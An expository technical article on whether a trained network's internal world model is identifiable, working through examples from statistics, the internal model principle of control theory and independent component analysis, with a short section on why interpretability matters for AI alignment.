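# Identifiability of learned representations: can a trained network's world model be uniquely read out?

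## What it means for a world model to be identifiable

A world model is a set of internal states, with rules for updating them, that track the state of an environment. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* (2025) likens it to a computational snow globe in which an AI system can try out a decision before making it. When engineers write a world model by hand, they name every variable. A neural network forms its own as training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, and no label shows which of its internal quantities represents, for example, the distance to a wall.

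Anyone trying to read a world model faces a problem that statisticians met decades ago, which is that many descriptions of the hidden quantities may fit the evidence equally well. If only one description fits, statisticians call the quantities identifiable. Most of the theory concerns intermediate cases, where the evidence determines some properties of the hidden quantities but not others.

### A ball in front of a camera

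Suppose a camera films, from the side, a ball rolling along a straight track at a steady speed. The ball has a position p, in metres, and a velocity v, in metres per second, which is negative when it rolls left. These are latent variables, quantities that help generate the data but that nobody observes directly. Together they form the vector z = (p, v).

The camera turns the ball's position and speed into pixels. A single frame shows where the ball is but not how fast it is moving, so let one observation x consist of two frames, a tenth of a second apart. The observation map g takes the position and speed, z, to that pair of frames, so x = g(z). The second frame matters because most of the theory needs g to be injective, meaning that different latent values never produce the same observation. *Indeterminacy in Generative Models* (Xi and Bloem-Reddy, 2022) notes that without injectivity, recovering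 latent variables from data is not a well-defined problem.

A network trained on observations of the ball contains an encoder f, a learned function that maps each observation to a representation. The representation is the vector of internal activations the network computes for that observation. Composing f with g gives h(z) = f(g(z)), which maps the ball's true state z to the network's representation of it. h can be simple even if g and f are very complicated. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, describe the ideal as an f that inverts g, so that one component of the representation would equal p and another would equal v.

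The network might instead hold the ball's position in the first frame, p, and its position in the second, p + 0.1v. Subtracting the first number from the second and multiplying by ten gives the speed, so no information is missing. This is a sensible model of a rolling ball, but a researcher looking for an activation that represents speed would not find one.

### The formal definition

Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, explain the classical definition with a coin. If θ is the probability of heads, enough tosses reveal θ. Now replace the coin with a computer that draws a hidden number from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and prints "heads" whenever the number is zero or more. The frequency of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a deviation of 2 gives exactly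 the same data as a mean of 3 with a deviation of 6, however long the computer runs. A model is identifiable when this cannot happen, that is, when equal distributions of data imply equal parameters:

P_θ₁ = P_θ₂ ⟹ θ₁ = θ₂.

Identifiability is a property of the model, not of the estimation method, so a better algorithm can't make an unidentifiable model identifiable. Hyvärinen and his co-authors think it is futile to interpret the quantities estimated from such a model.

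For latent variables, strict equality is usually too much to ask. Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of colour, which one person may record as amounts of red, green and blue and another as hue, saturation and brightness. The images are identical and a fixed formula converts one record into the other. So the working definition allows for translation. Let a model consist of an observation map and a distribution over the latent variables, and suppose two such models, (g₁, P₁) and (g₂, P₂), give the same distribution of observations. Each observation then has a latent description z₁ under the first and z₂ under the second, with

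z₂ = g₂⁻¹(g₁(z₁)).

The model is identifiable up to a class of maps 𝒢 if, for every such pair, the translation g₂⁻¹∘g₁ belongs to 𝒢. The class 𝒢 is the remaining ambiguity. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) state the matching condition for a trained encoder f: it identifies the latent variables up to 𝒢 if f∘g belongs to 𝒢.

Xi and Bloem-Reddy proved that the ambiguity remaining under a set of assumptions is exactly the overlap of two sets of maps. The first set contains every translation g₂⁻¹∘g₁ that two permitted observation maps can form, and the second contains every map that carries one permitted latent distribution onto another. A theorist can therefore reduce the ambiguity by restricting how the world produces data, how the latent variables vary, or both. If g must be linear, only linear translations remain. If the latent variables must also be independent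 Gaussians of equal spread, only rotations and reflections remain, because the density of that distribution depends only on distance from the centre. If g may be any nonlinear function, far more translations remain, and an impossibility theorem shows that independence alone then cannot determine the latent variables.

### How much can stay ambiguous

The table lists the classes that recur in the literature, roughly from weakest guarantee to strongest. A probe is a small model trained to predict a chosen variable from a network's activations.

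| Remaining ambiguity | Form of h | What the network might hold for the ball | What a reader of the network can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any invertible map | h has an inverse | p and v after a whirlpool-like twist of the position–speed plane | Establish that the information is there, and extract it with a flexible nonlinear probe and many labelled examples |
| Reordering, with a separate nonlinear rescaling of each variable | hᵢ(z) = ψᵢ(z_π(i)) | v³ and eᵖ | Find one coordinate for speed, follow it and change it alone, without knowing its scale |
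| Affine map | h(z) = Az + b, A invertible | p and p + 0.1v | Recover both variables with a linear probe and a few labelled examples; single coordinates may mean nothing |
| Rotation or reflection | h(z) = Qz, Q orthogonal | (p − v)/√2 and (p + v)/√2, with p and v in standard units | The same, and also trust the distances and angles between states |
| Reordering with scaling | h(z) = PDz, P a permutation, D diagonal | −3.6v and 100p (leftward speed in km/h, position in cm) | Read each variable from one coordinate, once someone supplies its name, sign and unit |
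| Exact equality | h(z) = z | p and v | Read the values off |

The order is only rough because the classes do not all nest. Cubing a variable is not an affine map, and an affine mixture does not rescale each variable separately. Cubing distorts the scale but keeps each coordinate tied to one variable, whereas an affine mixture keeps the scale even but makes each coordinate depend on both variables. Researchers call a representation disentangled when each coordinate depends on a single latent variable, and an affine guarantee does not ensure this, however well a linear probe performs. Joshi and colleagues point out that the usual score for a linear probe, the share of variance it explains, does not distinguish an affine mixture from a clean one-to-one match. For example, a probe would read the ball's speed perfectly from the two-frame positions. Reports that a linear probe "found" a variable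 inside a network are therefore evidence for the affine row, but not for any stronger one.

Guarantees can also differ between parts of one model. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) describes recovery by blocks. With two balls on the track, for example, a network might separate the first ball's variables from the second's but mix each ball's position with its speed. In *Back to Parsimonious Latents* (2026), one theorem guarantees recovery of a world model's whole state only up to a smooth invertible map, but guarantees recovery of the task-relevant part, which an extra training objective constrains, up to an affine map.

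How much ambiguity is tolerable depends on the use. Xi and Bloem-Reddy give the general rule that an ambiguity is harmless for a task if every map in the class leaves the task's result unchanged. Klindt and colleagues prove a case of this for planning. If rotating the space of latent variables does not change the cost of a plan, a planner working in rotated coordinates chooses the same actions at the same cost as one working in the true coordinates. In *DSReg*, Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026) describe a task where the same rotation is harmful. A household robot must slide a cup to the left without moving a nearby knife. If one learned variable mixes the positions of the cup and the knife, adjusting it to move the cup can move the knife too.

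### Three separate questions

Does the representation match the world? This is structural identifiability, the condition that f∘g belongs to a stated class.

In *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) call agreement between separate training runs statistical identifiability. It requires that any two encoders f₁ and f₂ that fit equally well satisfy f₁ = h∘f₂ for some h in the class, exactly or within a tolerance ε. Nelson and colleagues say that statistical identifiability makes representations consistent, while structural identifiability makes them consistently correct. For example, a hundred networks that all encode p and p + 0.1v agree perfectly, but none has a coordinate for speed. Structural identifiability does, however, imply statistical identifiability. If every run matches the world up to a rotation, any two runs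 match each other up to a rotation, because undoing one rotation and applying another is again a rotation.

The third question is whether a single trained network, with all its weights known, has one correct interpretation. Suppose the network must predict whether the ball will pass a mark L within a second. It stores two positions, a = p and b = p + 0.1v, and computes 10b − 9a, which equals p + v. One reader reports that the network works out the speed and extrapolates, while another reports that it takes a weighted sum of two positions and never represents speed. Both accounts predict every output. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) define identifiability of explanation to mean that only one explanation meets fixed standards of validity. They tested for this on networks so small that the candidate explanations could be enumerated, and found many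 incompatible ones that met the standards.

Structural identifiability also presupposes a list of true variables to match. Joshi and colleagues use a circuit containing a resistor to show that more than one list can work. Temperature, resistance, current and voltage can all be measured, but two physical laws connect them, so only two can vary freely. A network that tracks only temperature and current therefore keeps as much information as one that tracks all four. Which list is right depends on what the person reading out the model wants to do. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) accordingly treats "ground-truth" variables as formal reference points for stating which distinctions someone could recover, without claiming that they are privileged in nature. This reading seems safer, and the theorems still hold under it.

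Theorems about structural and statistical identifiability assume unlimited data and training that reaches the best possible solution. Reizinger and colleagues list what this idealisation leaves out, including the network's starting weights, the course of training and the fact that real training often stalls. A positive theorem therefore describes a limit that no actual network reaches. A negative theorem is more readily applied to real networks, since a finite sample cannot determine what unlimited data leaves undetermined. However, it covers only what the data and the training objective determine, so some feature of the training process might still favour the same one of several equally good solutions every time.

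### Why alignment researchers care

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has written that dealing with risks such as deception will require seeing inside models much more clearly than anyone now can. In *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, Ruthenis (2023) argues that if people could read and edit an advanced system's world model, they could align the system even without understanding its plans and goals. They could train it toward a concept inside the world model, such as faithful obedience, instead of a measurable proxy, or they could discard everything except the world model and train a new decision-maker on top of it. The plan relies on the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that the structure of the world leads different minds to converge on certain concepts. It therefore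 assumes identifiability in the sense described above. A commenter on the essay objected that one physical world admits many models, which divide it up differently and may contain several rough copies of the same human concept. Ruthenis later changed the plan, and his *Research Agenda* (2025) proposes building a readable world model from scratch, on the grounds that nobody knows how to decipher neural networks.

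The pessimistic case against reading a trained network's model has four premises.

1. A competent system contains a model of its world.
2. Competence fixes that model only up to redescription.
3. Training does not choose among the descriptions.
4. Humans need one particular description.

Therefore nobody can read the model.

The internal model principle in control theory supports the first premise by establishing a version of it for certain regulators. Ruthenis cites a related theorem that an optimal system must carry all the information relevant to its decisions. The theorem doesn't require the system to carry other information, so a driving system need not represent the aeroplanes overhead.

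Different representations can produce the same behaviour. Let f map an input x to its representation, and let k be the part of the network that turns a representation into an action, so that the behaviour is k(f(x)). Replace f with h∘f, for any invertible h, and k with k∘h⁻¹. The behaviour is now k(h⁻¹(h(f(x)))) = k(f(x)), so it has not changed. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) draws the same lesson from the record of learned world models in planning, where success shows that a model is useful but leaves open whether it has identified the true state.

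The third premise is the most open to challenge. Zheng and colleagues observe that a representation that mixes an object's position with the lighting predicts a scene as well as one that separates them, so training for prediction alone does not favor the separated version. But Klindt and colleagues prove that, in a world with Gaussian latent variables, one training objective limits the possible representations to rotations and reflections of those variables. This still leaves some choice of representation, but far less than the premise implies.

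As for the fourth, the robot with the cup needs separate variables and the planner with rotation-proof costs does not.

The four premises alone do not establish the conclusion, because a reader may have outside knowledge that resolves the ambiguity. If the ambiguity in the ball's representation is affine, three observations with known position and speed are enough to remove it, provided the three states do not lie on one line in the position–speed plane. For d variables, the number is d + 1. If the ambiguity is an arbitrary invertible map, no finite set of labelled examples is enough. For a concept such as human values, it is also unclear who could supply even one reliable label.

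## The internal model principle fixes a model only up to a change of coordinates

The internal model principle is a family of theorems from control theory, the study of devices that hold a quantity at a target despite disturbances. It supports the premise that a competent system contains a model of its world. The first theorems, from the 1970s, covered linear systems. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, states the principle informally as the claim that a good controller contains a model of whatever process generates the signals it must track. We can also use the mathematics to work out how far such a model is fixed.

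### Thermostats and oscillators

Suppose a thermostat controls the heater in a room that loses heat at a steady 2 kilowatts. If the heater's output is proportional to the temperature error, zero error means zero heat, so the room settles a little below the target. An integrator solves this by adding up the error over time and setting the heater according to the running total. Once the error reaches zero, the total stops changing and the heater keeps supplying the 2 kilowatts that the room loses.

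The running total is a very small world model. The heat loss θ is constant, so it obeys θ̇ = 0 (its rate of change is zero), and the running total obeys the same equation when the room is at its target temperature. *Regulation without calibration* (2025) describes integral control as the clearest success of regulation theory, and notes that this internal model is necessary for handling arbitrary constant signals. Even this model leaves the scale of the total undetermined. If the heater gives 5 watts per unit of the total, the total settles at 400, and if it gives 10 watts per unit, the total settles at 200 and the room is just as warm.

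*The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) gives the standard pairs of signal and model: an integrator for a signal that steps to a new constant value, and an oscillator for a sinusoid. The principle requires the controller to copy only the process that generates the signals. Knowledge of the plant (the thing being controlled) helps to stabilise the system, but the controller need not contain a copy of it. For example, a thermostat does not need a model of the walls and windows.

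Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved the linear theorem in the mid-1970s. It concerns robust regulation, in which the error still goes to zero when the plant's parameters differ slightly from those the designer assumed. In the modern form proved in *Controller Design for Robust Output Regulation of Regular Linear Systems* (2015), a controller for a plant with finitely many outputs achieves this if and only if it incorporates a "p-copy" of the environment's dynamics. *Robust Controllers for Regular Linear Systems with Infinite-Dimensional Exosystems* (2016) defines the term. Let G₁ be the matrix (or, for infinitely many variables, the operator) that governs the controller's own dynamics, let ω_k run over the frequencies in the disturbance, and let Y be the space of regulated outputs. Then for every k,

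dim N(iω_k − G₁) ≥ dim Y,

where N is the null space. In other words, the controller needs an independent oscillation at each frequency for each output it regulates. A controller that steadies both the height and the tilt of a camera needs two oscillators per frequency.

This condition depends on the number of oscillations, not on the coordinates. An invertible change of coordinates T turns G₁ into TG₁T⁻¹, which moves the null space but does not change its dimension. So if one controller meets the condition, so does every controller that differs from it only by a change of coordinates.

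### A disturbance that turns 30 degrees per step

Suppose a camera stands on a swaying platform, which pushes on it with a force equal (in suitable units) to the platform's displacement w₁. The platform's state is the pair w = (w₁, w₂), where w₂ is its velocity, scaled and signed so that the pair travels round a circle. At each time step the pair turns by 30 degrees, so w(t+1) = Rw(t) with

R = [[0.866, −0.5], [0.5, 0.866]],

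where each inner bracket is a row. The sway repeats every twelve steps.

One controller that can steady the camera keeps a state c with c(t+1) = Rc(t) and applies the force −c₁. Once feedback has brought c into line with w, the two forces cancel. Now build another controller whose state is c̃ = Tc, with T = [[1, 1], [0, 1]]. It stores c₁ + c₂ and c₂, and its update matrix is

TRT⁻¹ = [[1.366, −1], [0.5, 0.366]].

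It applies the force −(c̃₁ − c̃₂). Since c̃₁ − c̃₂ = c₁, this force equals the original −c₁ at every step, so the camera is just as steady.

Three of the four matrix entries have changed, but the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) is still 1.732 and the determinant is still 1. For a rotation-like matrix with determinant 1, the trace equals 2cos θ, where θ is the angle per step, so θ is 30 degrees in both versions. An analyst with only the controller's update matrix, in either version, could therefore establish that the disturbance repeats every twelve steps and neither grows nor dies away.

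The same analyst could not tell which number is the displacement, since it is the first coordinate in the original controller and neither coordinate in the altered one. The analyst could not even tell the direction of rotation, because flipping one axis turns a rotation by 30 degrees into one by −30 degrees without changing the trace or determinant.

Even an analyst who finds exactly the matrix R inside the controller can misread its state, because some changes of coordinates M leave R unchanged (MRM⁻¹ = R). These are the matrices that commute with R, M = [[a, −b], [b, a]] with a and b not both zero, and each combines a rotation with a change of scale. For example, taking a = 0 and b = 2 doubles the state and turns it by 90 degrees. The resulting controller stores (−2c₂, 2c₁), updates this pair with R, and applies minus half of its second coordinate as the force. Its state has twice the platform's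 amplitude and runs a quarter of a cycle ahead. An analyst who took the first coordinate for the displacement would be reading a multiple of the velocity.

### Why it helps to know the inputs and outputs

The three controllers differ in the formula that turns the state into a force, which the analyst has not yet used. The force has a physical meaning that doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, built a theory on the contrast between a system's concrete inputs and outputs and its abstract state, which by definition nobody can measure directly. He asked how much of a linear system one can determine from a complete record of its responses to inputs.

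Write the system as x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) and y(t) = Cx(t), with input u, state x and output y. Many choices of A, B and C reproduce the same record. Kalman proved that if two of them are minimal, meaning that no system with fewer state variables would do, then a constant invertible matrix T connects their states. De Schutter (2000), in *Minimal state-space realization in linear system theory*, states the result in its sharper form, with exactly one such T. If x̃ = Tx, then

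Ã = TAT⁻¹, B̃ = TB, C̃ = CT⁻¹.

The original and altered camera controllers show how to find T. Compare the force that each cancels now and at the next step:

- now: c₁ = c̃₁ − c̃₂
- next step: 0.866c₁ − 0.5c₂ = 0.866c̃₁ − 1.366c̃₂

Solving these two equations gives c̃₂ = c₂ and c̃₁ = c₁ + c₂, which is the earlier matrix T. The freedom in phase and amplitude also disappears, because a matrix M that commutes with R and leaves the output formula unchanged must satisfy [1, 0]M = [1, 0], which forces a = 1 and b = 0. The update rule and one named output therefore determine the coordinates uniquely.

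To get a readable model from this, the analyst needs a second description whose variables already have names, such as a physicist's equations for the platform. T then translates the controller's numbers into displacement and velocity, much as labelled examples would. Without such a description, Kalman's theorem shows only that all minimal descriptions are equivalent, and gives no reason to prefer one.

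Kalman showed that the record of inputs and outputs determines only the part of a system that the inputs can control and the outputs reveal. A controller could carry a third variable that never affects the force, and that variable could follow any rule. Trained networks usually have far more activations than their tasks need, so we cannot assume they are minimal.

The ambiguity becomes much worse if a system's rules change over time, because the change of coordinates may then vary over time too. For example, multiplying a state that shrinks like e⁻ᵗ by e²ᵗ makes it grow like eᵗ, but a readout that divides by e²ᵗ gives the same output. Kalman concluded that it may not even be possible to tell from such a system's input–output record whether the system is stable. Nonlinearity is less of an obstacle in principle. *Existence and uniqueness of minimal realizations of nonlinear systems* proves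 a similar uniqueness result for a class of smooth (real analytic) systems, though the map between two minimal descriptions may then be nonlinear.

### The principle without linear algebra

Because neural networks are nonlinear, the more relevant form of the principle is one that assumes as little structure as possible. Wonham (1976) proved a version for abstract automata in *Towards an Abstract Internal Model Principle*, which he and Hepburn later refined. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) rebuilt that version using only sets and functions, which makes its assumptions easy to inspect.

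They first define a model. For systems that run without inputs, M models X if there is a function μ from the states of X to the states of M that reaches every state of M (it is surjective) and satisfies

μ(upd_X(x)) = upd_M(μ(x)),

where upd is the rule that produces the next state. Letting the world take a step and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then letting the model take a step. Mathematicians say that μ commutes with the dynamics. In the camera example, T does this between the original controller and the altered one.

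The theorems then need up to four assumptions.

1. The whole system consists of an environment, a plant and a controller. The environment runs by itself, the plant responds to the environment and the controller, and the controller observes the plant.
2. The controller succeeds. From any starting point, the whole system eventually enters a set S* of states that are all on target, and never leaves it.
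3. Within S*, the controller runs without feedback, so that its next state depends only on its current state.
4. Within S*, each state of the environment occurs together with exactly one state of the plant and controller.

Baltieri and colleagues prove from the first three assumptions that the controller, once on target, models the whole system, including itself. Their proof uses a map μ that takes a state of the whole system and keeps only the controller's part. This map reaches every state that the controller uses on target and, by the third assumption, it commutes with the dynamics. Adding the fourth assumption gives Hepburn and Wonham's theorem that the controller models the environment. Under that assumption, the environment's state determines the state of the whole system, which includes the controller's state, so there is a map from environment to controller.

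Baltieri and colleagues have doubts about the last two assumptions. The third assumption comes from the idea that the error is the controller's only input, so a controller with no error receives no input. But if there is noise and the target allows a margin, the controller has to keep reacting to stay within it. *Seven ways to improve the internal model principle* adds that in many real control systems the error shrinks without ever reaching zero, and that a controller running by itself could not stay matched to an environment with any randomness. A walking robot that uses its sensors at every step violates the assumption, even if it walks well.

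They find the fourth assumption hard to motivate in practice, and it fails in ordinary cases. Suppose two heaters warm the room, each with its own integrator. They stop adjusting when their combined output matches the heat loss, but how much each contributes depends on where the integrators started. One state of the environment then corresponds to many states of the controller, so there is no function from the first to the second. Wonham's own version includes much the same requirement in its definition of internal stability.

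### The copy may be coarser than the original

A popular slogan, from a 1970 paper by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, is that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. A model in the sense of a surjective map from states of the world to states of the controller need not be a full replica, since the map can send many states of the world to one state of the controller.

Suppose a disturbance cycles through twelve states, pushing left in the even-numbered ones and right in the odd-numbered ones. A controller that alternates between two states can cancel it perfectly. The map from each disturbance state to "even" or "odd" is surjective and commutes with the dynamics, so the controller fully meets the definition of a model. But each controller state corresponds to six disturbance states, and no one could tell from the controller which of the six is present. A controller that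 always stays in one state even counts as a model of anything it regulates. Thobani makes this point about Conant and Ashby's theorem in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, using the example of a golf green that slopes so steeply towards the hole that any putt goes in. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is then a perfect regulator, but it carries no information about where the hole is.

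Wonham's 2018 theorem does guarantee a faithful copy, under a condition called exosystem detectability ("exosystem" is the control theorist's word for the environment). The condition requires that the full sequence of controller states from a given moment on determine the state of the whole system at that moment. Suppose two on-target states of the whole system share a controller state. Since the controller runs by itself, its later states are then also the same. By detectability, the two system states must be the same, so the map from on-target states to controller states is one-to-one.

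The twelve-state disturbance fails this test, since the sequence "even, odd, even, odd" fits six different starting points. Wonham notes that one can drop the condition by replacing the environment with its "observable factor", the part that affects the controller. *The internal model principle a straightforward explanation* describes how to do this by lumping together any states that lead to the same sequence of controller states. After lumping, the disturbance has two states and the controller copies it exactly. The mathematics is valid, but the list of environmental states now depends on the controller, and the exact copy is only of the two lumped states. The controller still does not track all twelve original states.

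The controller's behaviour can also reduce what it needs to model. In *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) treat all histories that lead to the same predictions about the future as one state of the model. For a given prediction task, the smallest such model is unique apart from the names of its states, which is a counterpart of Kalman's result for discrete random processes. Different tasks give different models. In their example, the agent's action either redraws a hidden bit by coin toss or holds it fixed, and each observation is a noisy reading of the bit. Predicting the observations for every possible sequence of actions takes infinitely many states, because longer runs of holds keep producing new degrees of confidence about the bit. If the agent's policy never holds more than twice in a row, a finite number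 of states is enough to predict what actually happens. A network trained only on such interactions could predict them perfectly with a model that does not cover a third consecutive hold.

### The map belongs to the analyst

Baltieri and colleagues state that the map μ exists outside both systems, in the structural description that a designer or control theorist gives of them. None of these theorems places it inside the controller. The camera controller holds two numbers and a rule for updating them, and it neither contains nor needs a statement that these numbers stand for a platform.

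Baltieri and colleagues also show that one can read the map backwards, taking each controller state as the belief that the world is in one of the states that map to it. In the twelve-state example, the controller state "even" becomes the belief that the disturbance is in one of six states. These beliefs change over time as Bayesian filtering (updating beliefs about a changing hidden quantity) requires, although they only specify which states are possible, without assigning them probabilities. The filtering is rudimentary because the controller does not use its observations while it is on target.

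Thobani argues that definitions of this kind count far too many things as models. Suppose waves alternate between high and low, and a radioactive rock lies on the beach. If the first wave is high, it throws the rock permanently up the beach, and if it is low, it drags the rock permanently to the seabed. The rock's decay shows its age. One can work out the height of every later wave from the rock's location and age, so one can sort the rock's states into two groups that alternate exactly as the waves do. The rock therefore satisfies the formal criteria for an internal model of the sea. But the match comes entirely from the sorting, and a person who could sort the states only by looking at the waves would learn nothing from the rock. Thobani proposes that a real model must have variables that some agent can use to make predictions that guide the agent's behaviour.

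That proposal seems right for anyone who hopes to read a network, since a correspondence that the network never uses is a poor guide to what it will do next. But it adds a requirement to the principle, one that the theorems above do not guarantee.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, accept this permissiveness as part of their result. They drop the assumption that the controller runs without feedback, and prove that whenever an agent succeeds at regulation, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment that it updates consistently. The construction starts from a set of joint agent–environment states that the system never leaves and in which the agent always meets its goal. The belief attributed to the agent in a given state is the list of environmental states paired with that state in the set. The theorem covers both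 a doorstop, whose single attributed belief never changes, and a detective who eliminates suspects one by one, whose attributed beliefs follow the evidence. It does not separate the two cases, and the paper leaves a measure of how far a model is from trivial to future work. Virgo and colleagues also stress that the observer chooses where the agent ends, what its goal is and which set of states to start from, so another observer may attribute different beliefs to the same system.

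## Why unlabelled data cannot fix the underlying variables

Control theory does not fix the coordinates of an internal model, but patterns in a network's training data might. Statisticians have studied this possibility as independent component analysis (ICA). They assume that the latent variables are statistically independent, meaning that the value of one gives no information about the others, and search for a transformation of the data whose outputs are also independent. If the data are a linear mixture of the latent variables, this search recovers them unless two or more are Gaussian. If the mixing can be any smooth invertible function, the search has infinitely many solutions, and nothing in the data favours one over another.

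### Linear mixtures

Suppose two people talk at once while two microphones record them. Each microphone picks up a weighted sum of the voices, so x = As, where s contains the two voices (the "sources"), x contains the two recordings and A is a matrix of unknown weights. The task in independent component analysis (ICA) is to estimate both A and s from x.

*Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja, 2001) uses two independent sources to illustrate why this is possible. Each source is equally likely to take any value in a fixed range, so a plot of one against the other fills a square. The matrix A turns the square into a parallelogram whose edges point in the directions of A's columns, so a plot of enough recordings shows those directions.

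Most distributions have no such edges, so practical methods instead start by whitening the recordings, which means transforming them linearly so that they are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. After whitening, only a rotation or reflection is still unknown. For n sources, this cuts the number of unknowns from n² to n(n − 1)/2, and for two sources it leaves a single angle.

The central limit theorem helps to find that angle. A sum of independent variables is usually closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, so a mixture of voices is usually closer to Gaussian than a single voice. The method therefore rotates the axes until its outputs are as far from Gaussian as possible. One measure of this is kurtosis, which equals E[y⁴] − 3 for a variable y with mean 0 and variance 1, and is zero if y is Gaussian. A uniform source has a kurtosis of −1.2. An equal mixture of two independent uniform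 sources, (s₁ + s₂)/√2, has a kurtosis of only −0.6, because each source contributes its own kurtosis times the fourth power of its weight, which is ¼ here.

*Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) gave this approach its theoretical basis. *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (Schell and Oberhauser, 2021) restates Comon's theorem for whitened data. The theorem assumes that the sources are independent, none is constant and at most one is Gaussian. Under these assumptions, rotating or reflecting the whitened data gives mutually independent outputs if and only if those outputs are the original sources, up to order and scale.

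The theorem rests on a result by Darmois and Skitovich. If two weighted sums of the same independent variables are themselves independent, then every variable that appears in both sums is Gaussian. A non-Gaussian source can therefore appear in only one output. The theorem still holds with one Gaussian source, because two outputs that shared only that source would be correlated, and so not independent.

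The recordings don't determine the order or scale of the sources. Doubling a voice and halving its column in A leaves the recordings unchanged, as does renumbering the speakers along with their columns. This is the class "reordering with scaling", one row above exact equality in the earlier table. Wang and Seigal (2024), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, note that the condition on Gaussian sources is necessary and sufficient only if there are at least as many recordings as sources, and they derive a separate condition for when there are more sources than recordings.

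### Why Gaussian sources fail

Two independent Gaussian sources with mean 0 and variance 1 have the joint density

p(s₁, s₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2).

If the sources are independent Gaussians with equal variance, their joint density depends only on the distance from the centre, so a rotation doesn't change it. The excess kurtosis is zero in every direction, so no direction stands out. If U is a rotation, the sources Us with the weights AU⁻¹ give exactly the same recordings as the sources s with the weights A.

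Hyvärinen and colleagues also explain the failure by counting. Means and covariances fully determine a Gaussian distribution, and n recordings have only about n²/2 distinct covariances, too few to determine the n² entries of A. If only some of the sources are Gaussian, ICA still recovers the others and leaves the Gaussian ones mixed only with one another.

### Nonlinear mixtures

What a camera records depends nonlinearly on positions and speeds. The natural extension of ICA therefore lets x = g(s), where g can be any smooth invertible function. This adds some unavoidable but fairly harmless ambiguity. If s₁ and s₂ are independent, so are s₁³ and exp(s₂), so at best we can recover the sources up to their order and a separate nonlinear rescaling of each.

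A more serious problem is that variables can be independent even when each one mixes several sources. An example from Schell and Oberhauser can be applied to a dart thrown at a board. Suppose the dart's horizontal and vertical errors are independent Gaussians of equal spread. Its distance and direction from the bullseye are then also independent of each other, though each depends on both errors. Either pair determines the other, so knowing only that the right variables are independent is not enough to choose between the pairs.

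The dartboard is a special, symmetrical case, but Georges Darmois found a construction in 1952 that works for practically any data. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, used such constructions to show that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing function is unrestricted. They published the full theory in a journal article in 1999. For two observed variables, the construction is

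y₁ = F(x₁), y₂ = F(x₂ | x₁).

Here F(x₁) is the fraction of all observations whose first variable is at most x₁, which is the percentile of x₁ on a scale from 0 to 1. F(x₂ | x₁) is the percentile of x₂ among only the observations with the same x₁. Percentiles of a continuous variable are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so y₂ has the same uniform distribution whatever value x₁ takes. Since y₁ depends only on x₁, y₁ and y₂ are independent.

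The rolling ball shows how little this independence narrows down the possible variables. Let its position p be uniform between 0 and 1 metre and its velocity v be uniform between 0 and 10 metres per second, independently of each other. Suppose the observed variables are the ball's positions in two frames, x₁ = p and x₂ = p + 0.1v. Then y₁ is the percentile of the ball's position. Among balls with the same starting position, the faster ones are further along in the next frame, so y₂ is the percentile of the velocity, and the construction recovers the right variables.

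If we swap the frames and begin with x₂, the new y₁ is the percentile of the later position, and the new y₂ is the percentile of the earlier position among balls with the same later position. A ball at 0.2 metres moving at 3 metres per second gets the values (0.125, 0.4), while a ball at 0.6 metres with the same velocity gets (0.405, 0.667). Both values differ between the two balls, so neither variable represents velocity. Yet the two variables are as independent and uniform as position and velocity. Comon's theorem would rule them out and leave p and v if the observation map had to be linear, but nothing in the data rules them out when the map may be nonlinear.

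Hyvärinen and Pajunen's version handles any number of variables. It takes the percentile of x₃ among observations that share the same x₁ and x₂, and so on. Since any observed variable can go first, *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) points out the absurd consequence that every observed variable qualifies as an independent component. In an image, that would include the brightness of a single pixel. Assuming non-Gaussian sources no longer helps, because rescaling each variable separately can give it whatever continuous distribution the theorist assumes.

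*Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) adds that the construction yields independent variables even if the true sources are dependent. So if a nonlinear method finds independent variables in a data set, that does not show that the world contains any.

### The impossibility theorem of 2019

In the 2010s many machine learning researchers hoped to obtain disentangled representations by training networks on unlabelled images. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this is impossible without further assumptions.

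Let d > 1, and let z have any distribution whose density factorises as p(z) = p(z₁)p(z₂)…p(z_d). Then there is an infinite family of bijective functions f from the support of z (the set of values z can take) to itself such that

- ∂fᵢ(u)/∂uⱼ ≠ 0 almost everywhere, for all i and j;
- P(z ≤ u) = P(f(z) ≤ u) for all u in the support.

The condition on the derivatives means that every new variable changes when any single old one changes, so z and f(z) are completely entangled. The condition on the probabilities means that the new variables still have the same joint distribution as the old ones.

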